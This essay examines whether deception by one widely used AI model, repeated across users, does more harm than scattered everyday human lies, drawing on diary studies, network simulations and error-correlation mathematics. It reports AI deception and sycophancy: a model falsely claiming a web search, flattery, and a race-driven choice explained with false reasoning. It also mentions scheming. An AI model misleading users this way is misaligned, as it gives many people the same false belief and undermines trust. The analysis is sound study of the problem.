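# Correlated AI deception and scattered human lies: does the harm still average out?

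## The question: many scattered lies or one repeated pattern

AI deception is model output that systematically gives users a false belief, for instance by reporting a web search that never took place. People have always deceived one another often, yet ordinary social life survives it. It is less clear that social life can also tolerate deception by a language model, a program that writes text in answer to requests, because one model can mislead very many people in the same way.

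Suppose a thousand people each flatter a different friend about a different thing, such as a dry cake or a bad haircut. The friends end up with a thousand small false beliefs, hardly any two of them about the same subject. Now suppose a thousand people consult one model on the same day, and it tells each of them that it searched the web when it didn't. The number of falsehoods is the same, but now a thousand people share a false belief about how their answers were produced, and they all got it from one source. This example simplifies a real problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list deceiving the user about tool use among the misbehaviours they tracked in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and they measure rates per hundred thousand turns of conversation.

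### Lies, white lies and AI deception

*Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), the main diary study of everyday lying, provides a usable definition for human lies. DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues asked participants to record their lies for a week and told them that "a lie occurs any time you intentionally try to mislead someone". Participants averaged one or two lies a day. The definition covers gestures and true remarks chosen to mislead, as well as plain falsehoods. Philosophers usually define lying more narrowly. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar must make a statement to another person, believe it false, and intend that person to believe it. On this account, a woman who answers her boyfriend's question about an ex with a true but misleading remark tries to deceive him without lying. The diary definition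 suits this comparison better because the boyfriend may end up with the same false belief either way.

A white lie is a minor lie told mainly to spare or please the person who hears it. One participant in the diary study told a woman in chemotherapy that she looked well, so as not to add to her worries. DePaulo and colleagues call such lies other-oriented, but their category is a little wider than white lies. It also includes a lie about the cost per square foot, told to make money for a company. A white lie is still a lie because the speaker means the hearer to believe something false.

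Requiring intent is awkward for AI systems, and several definitions drop it. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system qualifies if its behaviour regularly tends to create false beliefs because it is optimising for something other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing the user, even if it does not literally have beliefs or goals. The paper's examples include sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate, which is the closest model equivalent of a white lie. They also include false accounts of reasoning. One model gave a long explanation for picking a particular crime suspect, when measurements showed that race had driven the choice. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also sets intentions aside but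 adds that the false belief must benefit the system.

Not everyone accepts this. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts as deception only a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) goes further, arguing that an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead and that the risk from scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) is entirely about intentions. That seems right for building a lie detector for models. But if a model falsely claims that its answer rests on a search, a user who believes it is equally wrong whether the claim came from a plan or a training accident. How many other users make the same mistake, and whether a second source would correct them, are also facts about the outputs and their readers. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021)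 likewise argues that the harms of lying do not depend on whether an AI system "believes" its false claims.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) brings intent back in by distinguishing a model that repeats a misconception because its training made that continuation likely from a model whose policy favours a false statement for its misleading effect. On this view, Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model misled. The difference could matter a good deal for correction, because a learned misconception stays the same while people look for it, whereas a policy that favours falsehoods for their effect might produce them mainly where nobody checks.

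### The argument in premises

The worry about correlated AI deception comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People lie often.
2. Society copes with this.
3. It copes because the lies are scattered: many people tell them, about different things and for different reasons.
4. The misleading output of one widely used model is not scattered.
5. So society may not cope with it.

The "may" in the conclusion is necessary. Even if human lies are bearable because they are scattered, something else could make correlated lies bearable too.

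The argument rests mostly on the claim that society copes with lies *because* they are scattered. But society may cope because most lies are trivial, or because liars who get caught lose friends and jobs. If so, a repeated pattern of lies instead of scattered ones might change little, provided these protections also work against a model, and it is not obvious that they do. Evans and colleagues point out that legal penalties and social censure for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, and that nobody knows quite how such standards would apply to an AI system. Flattery may also not stay trivial when a model produces it. In its guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic lists flattery alongside manipulation among the things people often see as corrosive, and tells the models to avoid sycophancy that does not serve the user's genuine interest.

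The premise that a model's misleading is not scattered isn't true by definition, even if AI deception means *systematic* misleading. That definition guarantees only that one model is disposed to mislead in the same way whenever similar requests come up, whoever asks. It doesn't guarantee that the resulting false beliefs match. Suppose a sycophantic model tells a supporter of some tax that the tax is wise, and tells an opponent that it is foolish. The model follows one pattern but pushes the two people in opposite directions. The thousand users with the invented web search presumably asked about a thousand different things. They share the false belief that the model searched the web, but whether they share any others depends on what they asked and what answers they got.

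### Three ways to average out, and one way to do without it

"The lies average out" can mean at least three things, and an argument that slides between them will prove too much.

Errors literally average out when they run in opposite directions and offset each other in a total or an average. For example, an employer asks the staff how long they spend travelling to work. Those who hope to work from home add ten minutes, those who want to look keen take ten off, and the average is about right although nearly every answer is a lie. This only works if the answers can be added up, the errors run both ways, and somebody uses the total or average rather than a single answer. White lies fit badly because they tend to run one way. DePaulo and colleagues found that participants who lied about their feelings faked positive ones far more often than negative ones. If ten friends all overpraise a bad novel,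 the average of their opinions is still too favourable.

The thousand flatteries are better described as dispersed than as cancelling out, because dispersal requires neither opposing errors nor detection. Suppose a woman is told that her muffins are the best ever, and a man across town is told that his singing has improved. Both now believe something false, and quite possibly nobody will ever correct them. But because the lies are about unrelated matters, they do not add up to one widespread false belief.

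Cross-checking can also expose a false statement, because a second source that does not share the error can contradict it. If a plumber tells a householder that her boiler is beyond repair, she can call another plumber, who mends it. One more plumber is enough, as long as he does not share the first one's error or motive. But if she asks a model, and then asks a neighbour who got his answer from the same model, she has consulted one source twice without knowing it.

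Sameness does not damage cancellation, dispersal and cross-checking equally. If a model gives every user the same wrong date for a treaty, the errors neither cancel nor disperse, but any decent reference book still contradicts the date. A uniform falsehood is in one respect easier to catch than one that varies, because it also reaches the experts. Evans and colleagues observe that a person can write an article for millions of readers, but each reader sees the same words. A conversational system, by contrast, could lie to the people who know least about a topic and tell the truth to those who know more, so that nobody able to expose the lie ever sees it. In that case, the variation between users is what damages cross-checking.

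Discounting is often confused with these, but it does not depend on averaging. A listener who knows the direction of a speaker's bias corrects for it. Estate agents call small flats cosy, and a buyer who has viewed a few of them reads "cosy" as small. In the extreme case, no one is deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" when both understand that she would rather not see him. On the traditional definition, this is not a lie. Similarly, participants in the diary study did not have to record saying "fine" in reply to a perfunctory "How are you?"

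People can discount what a single speaker says if the speaker always leans the same way, so sameness can make discounting easier. A single model that always overpraises essays is easier to correct for than a thousand acquaintances with unknown motives. But people have to know the lean first, which is difficult because an invented web search can look just like a real one to the person reading the answer. Experience does make people warier. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT and interviewed twelve. They found that users grew more cautious after meeting deceptive information, which they define to include over-simplified and outdated answers. The same users came to trust the system more once they saw advantages in using it, so the caution may not last. General caution is also imprecise because, as Evans and colleagues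 note, people who cannot tell true statements from false ones can only disbelieve the false by disbelieving the true as well.

### Correlation and shared bias

Correlation describes how strongly the errors or lies of two sources go together. A correlation of 0 means they are unrelated, and 1 means they always go together. Two friends who guess the length of a drive will make fairly unrelated errors if each relies on his own experience. If both look at the same outdated map, their errors will be closely related, and asking the second friend will add little.

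A shared bias is an error in the same direction across all sources. If a factory sets all its bathroom scales to read two kilos too high, the readings from ten of them will still differ slightly. Averaging the readings removes those differences, but the two-kilo error remains, even with ten thousand scales.

Bias and correlation can occur separately. Friends who flatter a novelist may each decide alone how far to exaggerate, so one friend's exaggeration doesn't predict another's. But they all exaggerate upwards, so they share a bias with almost no correlation. A model could instead have correlated errors without bias. Suppose its estimates are too high on some questions and too low on others, with no bias overall, but everyone who asks a given question gets the same wrong number. The errors are then perfectly correlated between users.

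Human white lies already share a bias towards the pleasant, and society lives with it, so the contrast between scattered human lies and uniform machine lies isn't simple. One model can add repetition of a specific falsehood, giving the same wrong number or describing the same invented search to households that have nothing else in common.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept that people lie often. Those who think correlation prevents the harm from averaging out accept all four premises, but they object to using the second as reassurance. In their view, the fact that society copes with scattered lies is no basis for predicting how it would cope with any other kind.

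Those who think correlation adds little harm deny that society copes with human lies because they are scattered. They can argue that people discount what they are told, which works whether or not lies are scattered, or that most lies matter little. They can also deny that a model misleads everyone in the same way, since users phrase their requests differently and may get different answers. Even if they grant every premise, they can reject the conclusion because a fault repeated across many conversations leaves more traces than scattered lies do, and someone is responsible for it and can fix it. *Truthful AI* partly supports both sides. It warns of one system telling personalised lies to millions of people, but Evans and colleagues also expect that people could monitor AI systems more effectively than they monitor each other, and automate much of the checking.

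The dispute depends on three questions of fact, so argument alone will not take it much further. The first is how alike a model's misleading answers are from user to user, since people may receive the same falsehood or only the same habit with different contents. The second is whether people believe the falsehood. A shared error does little harm if nobody believes it, and even one that people believe does less harm if they still ask a doctor or open a book afterwards. The third is whether someone finds and corrects a shared fault sooner than scattered ones. A developer may stop the invented searches for every user by retraining one model, which nobody can do for a thousand flatterers, but the model will keep producing them until the developer discovers the problem.

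## How often people lie, and why society copes

The claim that people frequently lie rests largely on two diary studies from 1996. DePaulo and colleagues recruited 77 college students, who received course credit, and 70 people from the local community, aged 18 to 71, who were paid. For seven days, participants filled in a form for each social interaction that lasted ten minutes or more, and recorded every lie they told, however short the conversation. To encourage honest reporting, the researchers had participants choose their own identification numbers and leave their names off the forms. Participants could also write "rather not say" in place of a lie's content, so that an embarrassing lie still counted.

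The students recorded 1,058 lies, an average of 1.96 a day each, and the community members recorded 477, an average of 0.97. The students lied roughly once in every three interactions and the community members once in every five. Over the week, the students lied to 38% of the people they dealt with one to one, and the community members to 30%. One student and six community members recorded no lies. These totals leave out the polite "fine" in reply to "How are you?"

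DePaulo and colleagues classed only about 26% of the students' lies and 24% of the community members' lies as told for someone else's sake, while 45% and 57% served the liar. The rest, such as lies told to entertain or to simplify an answer, did neither. The self-serving lies were more often about pride than material gain. One participant claimed that their father was an ambassador, and others lied to escape embarrassment or disapproval. Kind lies were about as common as self-serving ones only when two women were talking. So if society copes with everyday lying, the kindness of liars can't be the main reason.

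### A few people tell most of the lies

The average of one or two lies a day comes largely from a small minority who tell many. For *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The mean was 1.65, close to the diary figures, but 60% of respondents reported no lies. About 5% told half of all the lies, and 1% told nearly a quarter. Among those who had lied, the number of people reporting x lies fell roughly in proportion to x to the power of −1.2, so for every ten people who told two lies, about four told four.

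The 60% who reported no lies in a day may still lie on other days. In a follow-up survey of 225 students, 29% reported no lies in the past day, but 92% had lied in the past week. A one-day survey will usually miss someone who lies once a week. The skew remains over a week, though it is milder. When Serota and colleagues reanalyzed the records of the 77 students in the diary study, they found that the seven most frequent liars had told 26% of the lies.

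A one-day survey also can't distinguish people who lie often from people who happened to lie often that day. Serota, Levine and a third researcher therefore asked more than 630 people to report their lies every day for three months, and collected reports of over 116,000 lies. According to UAB News (2021), the news service of Levine's university, about three-quarters of participants consistently told zero to two lies a day. About 6% averaged more than six, and Levine put the top 1% at more than fifteen, "day in day out". But individuals also varied a good deal from day to day. Markowitz (2022) points out that the participants were university students, who may not lie at the same rate as other adults. The skew does not seem to be limited to the United States. Serota and Levine (2014) found it in the United Kingdom, and Levine, in *A Few Prolific Liars*, lists further studies in South Korea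 and Japan.

Markowitz also reports that 90% of the lies in the three-month study were white lies, which seems to contradict the diary study. The two studies probably classify lies differently. A press report on Serota and Levine's survey work, *Professor's research finds most lies are told by 'a few prolific liars'* (2014), contrasts "little white lies" with "big lies", such as lying about whether you love someone. "White" here seems to mean small, regardless of who benefits. By that definition, a student who invents an excuse for missing a lecture has told a white lie, while DePaulo and colleagues would count it as self-centred. Both findings can be true if most lies are small and self-centred.

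The skew weakens the premise that people lie often, because a typical person tells few lies on a typical day. It also makes human lies less scattered than the averages imply. If a man tells fifteen lies a day, his family and colleagues get many of their false beliefs from the same source. But he can mislead only the people he talks to, and they can compare what he told them or stop believing him. Serota and colleagues speculate that frequent liars are also likely to be unusually convincing, since people who are bad at lying probably avoid it.

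All of these figures are self-reported. Participants in the diary study thought they had recorded about nine lies in ten. DePaulo and colleagues suspected the true total was higher, and thought any bias in reporting would probably favour trivial and kind lies over serious and selfish ones. Serota and colleagues checked their student survey by asking respondents how many lies other people had told them that day. The average was 2.79, against 2.34 for the respondents' own lies, so people either under-report their own lies a little or slightly overestimate how often others lie. Serota and Levine also cite other researchers' findings that self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying.

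The diary study's ratio of lies to interactions is less reliable. Participants recorded a conversation of under ten minutes only if it contained a lie, so many short honest conversations are missing. Serota and colleagues criticise the ratio for this reason. The real share of conversations that contain a lie is presumably lower than one in three or one in five.

### Why people can afford to believe each other

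The simplest explanation for why society copes is that most of these lies matter little. On a nine-point scale from trivial to very serious, participants in the diary study rated their lies at just over 3 on average. They planned them little, and said they would tell about three-quarters or more of them again. Interactions that involved lies were somewhat less pleasant. Students rated them at 6.4 for pleasantness, against 7.0 for the others, and the gap in the community group was a little wider. It isn't clear how much of the difference the lies caused, because people may lie more when a conversation is already awkward.

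Those ratings of seriousness leave out the people who heard the lies, a weakness DePaulo and colleagues acknowledge. A man who says he is working late may find the lie less serious than his wife would. They add that listeners would not necessarily judge the lies more harshly, since some people would rather hear a kind lie about their muffins than the truth.

Politeness conventions reduce the harm further, because a listener who knows the convention isn't misled. *Effects of Deception in Social Networks* (Iñiguez, Govezensky et al., 2014) mentions many small-scale societies in which people give the answer they think the questioner would like, since an unexpected answer would be rude. Someone who grew up there presumably knows that such an answer may be untrue, but a visitor asking for directions may not. Conventions can't account for most of the lies recorded in the diaries, though. Participants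 rated how far their listeners had believed them at 6.7 or 6.8 out of 9, which is higher than they would rate a lie that the listener recognised as a formality.

People mostly believe the lies they hear, and Levine (2014) argues that this is sensible. In his truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This presumption makes communication efficient, because nobody has to investigate every remark, and it is usually right, because most messages are honest. It also leaves people vulnerable to the occasional lie.

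Experiments on lie detection make believing others look more foolish than it is. On average, people judge correctly about 54% of the time whether a statement is true or a lie, which is barely better than tossing a coin. But in almost all these experiments half of the statements are lies, which is nothing like ordinary conversation. Park and Levine worked out how accuracy changes with the proportion of honest messages. As Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, explains the model, it comes to this:

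accuracy = h × T + (1 − h) × L

Here h is the share of messages that are honest, T is the share of honest messages that the listener correctly accepts, and L is the share of lies that the listener correctly rejects. A listener who accepts 75% of honest messages and catches 33% of lies is 54% accurate when half of all messages are lies, as in the laboratory. If only one message in twenty is a lie, her accuracy rises to about 73%, although she is no better at spotting lies. Someone who believes everything would be 50% accurate in the laboratory but 95% accurate in the more honest setting, far better than the listener who judges each message.

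This is a good explanation of why individuals can reasonably trust each other, but it doesn't depend on lies being scattered, because the formula depends only on how many lies there are. If a hundred people each hear a hundred messages, five of them lies, and believe everything, they end up with five hundred false beliefs between them. Accuracy is 95% whether these are five hundred different falsehoods or five that all hundred people share. We can't tell from truth-default theory whether the society with five shared falsehoods is worse off, which is the question in the dispute about correlation.

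### Simulations in which lies hold a network together

Low stakes and default trust would explain why society tolerates lies. Iñiguez and colleagues propose that it also benefits from some of them. They built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple simulated people, called agents, follow fixed rules while the researchers watch what pattern emerges. Each agent has a private opinion x on a single topic, between −1 for total disagreement and +1 for total agreement. It also has a public opinion y, which is the average of what it tells its neighbours in the network. The simulation starts with random opinions and random links, and then repeats these steps:

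1. Each agent tells its neighbours an opinion. If the two have a neighbour in common, the speaker reports x truthfully. Otherwise it mixes the truth with a lie.
2. Each agent adjusts its private opinion in response to what its neighbours tell it, and also to the public opinions of agents further away, which count for less with distance. Some agents lean towards the crowd and some against it.
3. The link between two neighbours grows stronger or weaker, depending on their private and public opinions. A link whose strength reaches zero breaks.
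4. At longer intervals, the program replaces broken links with new ones and favours the agents who have the fewest.

The lie in the first step depends on an honesty parameter τ, which runs from 0 for complete dishonesty to 1 for complete honesty. A prosocial liar j, whose real opinion is xⱼ, tells neighbour i, whose public opinion is yᵢ, an opinion of τxⱼ + (1 − τ)yᵢ. This moves the stated opinion towards the neighbour's. An antisocial liar subtracts the second term instead of adding it, which moves the stated opinion away from the neighbour's. Suppose Anna's real opinion of a plan is 0.6, Ben's public opinion is −0.8, and τ is one half. Anna tells Ben −0.1 if she lies prosocially, which makes her sound undecided, and 0.7 if she lies antisocially, which makes her sound keener than she is.

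With τ at one half, prosocial lying produced two large communities, with strong links inside each and weak links between them. With complete dishonesty, these broke up into small honest cliques, but liars still connected them. Antisocial lying fragmented the network much more with τ at one half, and with complete dishonesty almost every agent ended up isolated. Moderately deceptive agents became the most important bridges between groups, while the most dishonest were marginal. Iñiguez and colleagues suggest that society may need some lies to run smoothly.

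It is worth looking at the rule for links before accepting this. The strength of the link between agents 1 and 2 changes in proportion to

|(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 3(y₁ + y₂)/2| − 1

so public agreement counts for three times as much as private agreement. Take two agents with firmly opposite private opinions, one at +1 and the other at −1. If both publicly take the same side, the formula gives 2 and their link strengthens. If each is open about its own view, the formula gives −1 and the link weakens. In other words, the modellers assumed that pretending to agree is good for a relationship and that open disagreement is bad for it. That may well be true of some friendships. But the conclusion that white lies preserve social ties is then largely an assumption, and the more interesting results are those about the shape of the network, such as the liars who serve as bridges.

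The categories also fit the diary data badly. Iñiguez and colleagues count lies that save face or gain an advantage as antisocial, so about half of the lies in the diaries would presumably be the kind that destroys networks. But in the equations, an antisocial lie pushes the speaker's stated opinion away from the listener's, and falsely claiming that your father is an ambassador doesn't do that. It is therefore unclear what the simulation implies about ordinary self-serving lies, which are the most common kind.

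Barrio, Govezensky and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics of deceptive interactions in social networks*, let the agents choose what to say each time. An agent compares what it would gain and lose by being honest with what it would gain and lose by lying. By being honest, it gains reputation, which the model measures by its number of links, but it loses more the further its true opinion is from the listener's public one. By lying, it gains more if the lie fits what it has told others and echoes what the listener has been telling it, and loses more the further the lie is from both its own real opinion and the listener's public one. In one of the two cases that the researchers solve, the best lie is halfway between those two opinions, so an agent at 0.8 speaking to one with a public opinion of −0.4 would claim to be at 0.2. Society can also punish lies by weakening the liar's links.

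Prosocial lies persisted in these simulations and antisocial lies became rare, although nobody had assigned the agents to either type. Nearly half of the agents lied prosocially less than 10% of the time, while about 20% lied all the time. This skew resembles the one in the surveys, but with many more constant liars. Punishment made little difference, and the proportion of liars was slightly lower without it. Agents who told small prosocial lies were again more central to the network than honest agents.

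The diary study doesn't confirm the simulations by Barrio and colleagues, who say their results roughly match it. They calculate that half of the students' one-to-one interactions contained a lie, compared with 53% in the simulation. But they divide all the students' lies, including many told in groups, by the number of one-to-one interactions alone. In the diary study, students told 0.30 to 0.34 lies per one-to-one interaction, depending on the sex of the two people. Barrio and colleagues also compare 0.38 in the simulation with 0.31 in the diaries, but the first figure is the average *size* of a lie and the second is the *number* of lies per interaction. The simulations may still be useful for thinking about how lies affect networks.

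The two simulations are also a poor guide to what a single widely used source of falsehoods would do, because neither includes a speaker who talks to everyone. Iñiguez and colleagues mention lies broadcast to a whole group, but set them aside as having a more direct and obvious effect on cohesion. Linking one agent to all the others would not add such a liar to their simulation, because agents there always tell the truth to a neighbour with whom they share another neighbour. An agent linked to everyone shares a neighbour with anybody who has at least one other link, so it would be honest with almost the entire population. Barrio and colleagues have no such rule, but in their simulation the agent with the most links gains the most from honesty. Both sets of rules therefore favour honesty in the speaker who could do the most damage by lying.

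The agents also have opinions on a topic with no right answer. They can mislead each other about what they think, but not about facts such as a treaty date or a boiler repair. A society could become more cohesive through white lies while also becoming more mistaken about facts, and neither simulation would show the mistakes.

### What the diaries imply about averaging out

The diaries show that everyday lies about feelings lean strongly towards the positive, so they don't cancel out. DePaulo and colleagues found that students pretended to feel more positively than they did in 25.2% of their lies, and community members in 23.8%, for instance by feigning interest or claiming not to mind something. Students faked a negative feeling in 3.0% of their lies and community members in 1.2%, a ratio of about eight to one among the students and twenty to one in the community group.

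This result covers only about a quarter of the lies. DePaulo and colleagues did not report the direction of the others, but many of them probably also skew in one direction, because people who lie about themselves usually want to look good. An exception was a student who claimed to have done poorly on calculus homework after doing very well. Hardly anybody averages what their friends say about their singing or their muffins, so even lies that ran in both directions would have little chance to cancel. Cancellation does not seem to be why society copes with everyday lies.

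The claim that lies are dispersed has much better support. About nine in ten lies in both groups were at least partly about the liar, such as what he felt, where he had been or how well he had done. Two people who lie about themselves are lying about different subjects. Both groups also told most of their lies in one-to-one conversations (61% for students and 72% for community members). An everyday lie therefore typically leaves one person with a false belief about one other person.

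The content of lies varies from person to person, but the kinds of lie people tell are much the same. DePaulo and colleagues sorted lies into fourteen subtypes, such as outright lies, exaggerations and lies about feelings, and compared how common each was among students and among people who mostly had jobs and families. The correlation was 0.95. People seem to share the same habits of lying, but their lies remain dispersed because each person applies those habits to his own life. Lies would become correlated only if the falsehoods themselves matched, as they sometimes do when a whole society believes the same myth. A one-week diary of private conversations is poorly suited to finding shared falsehoods of that kind.

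The diaries give only modest support to the idea that cross-checking exposes lies. At the end of the study, the students said that 23% of their lies had been found out, and the community members said 15%. Both groups said that well over half had not been, and were unsure about the rest. Some of those lies may have been discovered later, and a listener who sees through a lie may keep quiet about it. But most everyday lies seem to go undiscovered for at least a week or so.

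People seldom discover a lie by watching the liar's face. Levine reports that most lies discovered outside the laboratory come to light afterwards, because the liar confesses or some evidence contradicts the lie. Questioning the speaker doesn't help much. Listeners who hear someone being questioned are more inclined to believe the answers, but no better at telling true answers from false ones unless the questioner knows what to ask. Outside evidence therefore matters, as the idea of cross-checking requires, but confession doesn't depend on a second source. For most of the lies in the diaries, neither confession nor contradictory evidence came in time to protect the listener.

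Human lies, then, are scattered mainly in that they are about different things. It is harder to tell whether this is why society copes with them. The lies in the diaries were dispersed, but they were also mostly trivial and surrounded by many honest messages, and any of these could explain why they did little visible harm. Separating these explanations would require comparing scattered lies with equally trivial lies that all said the same thing, and neither the diaries nor the surveys contain such a group. DePaulo and colleagues also caution that serious lies need a different method of study, and that their data do not show what even little lies do as they accumulate.

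## The case that correlation defeats averaging out

Simple mathematics can partly supply the comparison that the diaries lack, because we can hold the number of lies fixed and change only how correlated they are. People who worry about correlated deception can argue that, for the same number of lies, correlation removes most of the benefit of having many sources and makes very large failures more likely.

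### Answers as policies

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to shape its Claude models in training, holds them to a stricter standard of honesty than many people set for themselves. Under this standard, Claude should not tell even the white lies that many people think are fine, such as saying they love a gift they dislike. One reason is that so many people talk to Claude. Anthropic describes its position as "an unusually repeated game", in which a dishonest answer that seems harmless in one conversation can badly damage later trust.

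The same document suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like *policies* than individual choices". That passage is about requests that a few people might misuse, such as asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, but the reasoning also applies to flattery. A woman who praises a friend's dull novel is making a choice about only that friend, while a model disposed to praise dull novels will do so for every novelist who asks.

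Anthropic also warns that "errors can compound or be duplicated across conversations", which may make them harder to correct. This warning is about a model taking drastic action on its own initiative, for instance after finding signs of fraud, and not about deception. None of these passages contains the whole argument that correlation defeats averaging out, but together they contain most of the reasons for it.

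Evans and colleagues add that lying on a large scale is difficult for humans because anyone who wants others to lie for him has to pay them, and any of them may expose him. With an AI system, he needs only a platform, the code and enough money for computing. Anthropic makes a similar point about illegitimate seizures of power, which have historically needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens who could refuse.

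However, Evans and colleagues worry more about scale and personalised lies than about correlation. One of their examples is an AI system that sells products by saying whatever is likely to lead to a sale. Such a system might tell one customer that a car is economical and another that it is fast. If both statements are false, the lies differ in content but share a bias, because each makes the customer who believes it more likely to buy the car.

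### Why more opinions stop helping

Suppose that n people each estimate the value of a house, and we take the average. Each person's error has two parts:

error of person i = b + uᵢ

Here b is the bias everyone shares, and uᵢ is the rest of person i's error. Over many houses, the positive and negative values of uᵢ cancel, so its average is zero. The average of its square is σ², the individual variance, which measures how widely one person's estimates spread.

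Correlation comes in when we multiply two people's errors, u₁ and u₂. If the errors are unrelated, their product is positive as often as negative and averages zero. If they are always identical, the product is u₁², which averages σ². In general, the product averages ρσ², where ρ is the correlation.

The error of the group's average is b plus the average of all the u's. When we square this, we get b², a middle term that averages zero, and the square of (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n. Multiplying out that last square gives n terms in which a person's error meets itself, each averaging σ², and n(n − 1) terms in which it meets someone else's, each averaging ρσ². All of this is divided by n², so:

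expected squared error = b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

Suppose valuers tend to go £10,000 too high (b), and their estimates vary with a standard deviation of £30,000 (σ). A single valuer is typically out by about £31,600, the square root of the expected squared error. If we average a hundred independent valuers, the typical error falls to about £10,400, which is almost entirely the shared bias. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about £23,500. With a correlation of 1, it stays at about £31,600 however many valuers we average.

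As n grows, the expected squared error approaches b² + ρσ², so asking more people removes neither the shared bias nor the correlated error. A buyer who knows the bias can subtract £10,000, but she can't correct the correlated error this way, because it makes the estimate too high for one house and too low for the next.

The formula also tells us how many independent sources a group of correlated ones is worth. The variance of an average of m independent sources is σ²/m. Setting this equal to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

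m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Taking the reciprocal gives 1/m = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. The last term can't be negative, so 1/m is at least ρ, and m can't exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive. With a correlation of 0.1, a crowd of any size is therefore equivalent to at most ten independent people.

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 sources are worth | 1,000 sources are worth | 1,000,000 sources are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
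| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small correlation between people's errors hardly affects averaging in a small group, but it severely limits averaging in a large one. If the correlation is 0.01, the errors of ten people average out about as well as those of nine independent people, while the errors of a million people average out only about as well as those of a hundred. This is the main mathematical reason to worry about a widely used model, even if its answers vary a good deal between users.

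### A million statements

Most everyday lies don't enter into any average, so it also helps to count the people who end up misled. Suppose people hear a million statements, each of which has a probability of 0.001 of being misleading. The expected number of misleading statements is 1,000, and correlation makes no difference to this. What it changes is how far the actual number is likely to be from 1,000. The standard deviation, which measures this distance, is the square root of:

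np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where p is the probability that any one statement misleads. If the statements are independent, the standard deviation is about 32. The actual number will almost always lie between 900 and 1,100. If either all the statements mislead or none does, it is about 31,600. In 999 cases out of a thousand nobody hears anything misleading, and in the remaining case everybody does.

A real model is unlikely to behave in either of these ways. Suppose the million statements answer 1,000 different questions, each asked by 1,000 people. For each question, there is a 0.001 probability that the model has learned a falsehood, which it repeats to everyone who asks. The expected number of misleading statements is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is also about 1,000. There is roughly a 37% chance that the model has learned no falsehoods, but if it has learned any, at least 1,000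 people receive the same false answer.

The average correlation across all pairs of statements in this example is only about 0.001, because most pairs are about different questions. Yet everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer. The overall correlation can therefore look negligible even when there is complete agreement on particular subjects. If the statements were independent, the thousand or so falsehoods would be spread over more than six hundred questions, and it would be rare for more than a few people to get a false answer to the same question.

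Correlation can concentrate false beliefs on the same subject without increasing their number, which is how it defeats dispersal. Whether that is worse depends on what people do with the belief. A thousand people who get the wrong boiling point for the same obscure chemical may be no worse off than a thousand people with unrelated errors. But if they all get the wrong deadline for the same benefit claim, the office that handles the claims has to deal with all their mistakes at once.

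### Asking twice

Cross-checking fails when every source a person consults is misleading. If each of k independent sources misleads with probability q, they all mislead with probability qᵏ. When q is 0.2, two sources both mislead 4% of the time, and three all mislead 0.8% of the time. If all three get the same answer from one model, they all mislead 20% of the time.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study a similar problem with loans and job applications in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Someone whom one bank wrongly rejects can apply to another, but if the banks use very similar models, applying to several can help little more than applying to one. This is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems built from the same parts. Cohen and colleagues credit Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with showing that a shared scoring rule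 can look best to each firm and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would.

Switching to a different model doesn't always restore the second opinion. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between errors caused by random choices during training and errors caused by the training data. Training again on the same data may correct the first kind but probably won't correct the second. For example, suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual but creditworthy group, and the banks all train their models on the same records of a thousand people. There is about a 37% chance that the records include nobody from the group, in which case every model may reject the group's members. To get that chance below 1%, the banks would need records of about 4,600 people.

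Cohen and colleagues analyze mistaken classifications, not deception, but the probabilities are the same if the shared error is a misleading answer. A householder who consults two models with different names may still be relying on the same data.

### Eleven advisers

In many decisions people follow a majority, which can be right even when several of its members are wrong. Suppose you have eleven advisers, each of whom misleads you with probability 0.2, and you do what most of them say. You go wrong only if at least six mislead you. If they are independent, the chance of this is:

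the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of C(11, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k advisers out of eleven. The sum is about 1.2%. If all eleven advisers are one model giving the same answer, the majority misleads you 20% of the time, the same as a single adviser would.

This calculation is an example of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong shrinks toward zero as the group grows. If each is more likely to be wrong, a larger group makes a wrong majority more likely. For example, if each of your advisers misleads you with probability 0.6, a majority of eleven independent ones misleads you about 75% of the time. You'd be better off if they were all the same model, which would mislead you 60% of the time. Correlation is a disadvantage only when the sources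 are mostly reliable, but that is presumably why people consult them.

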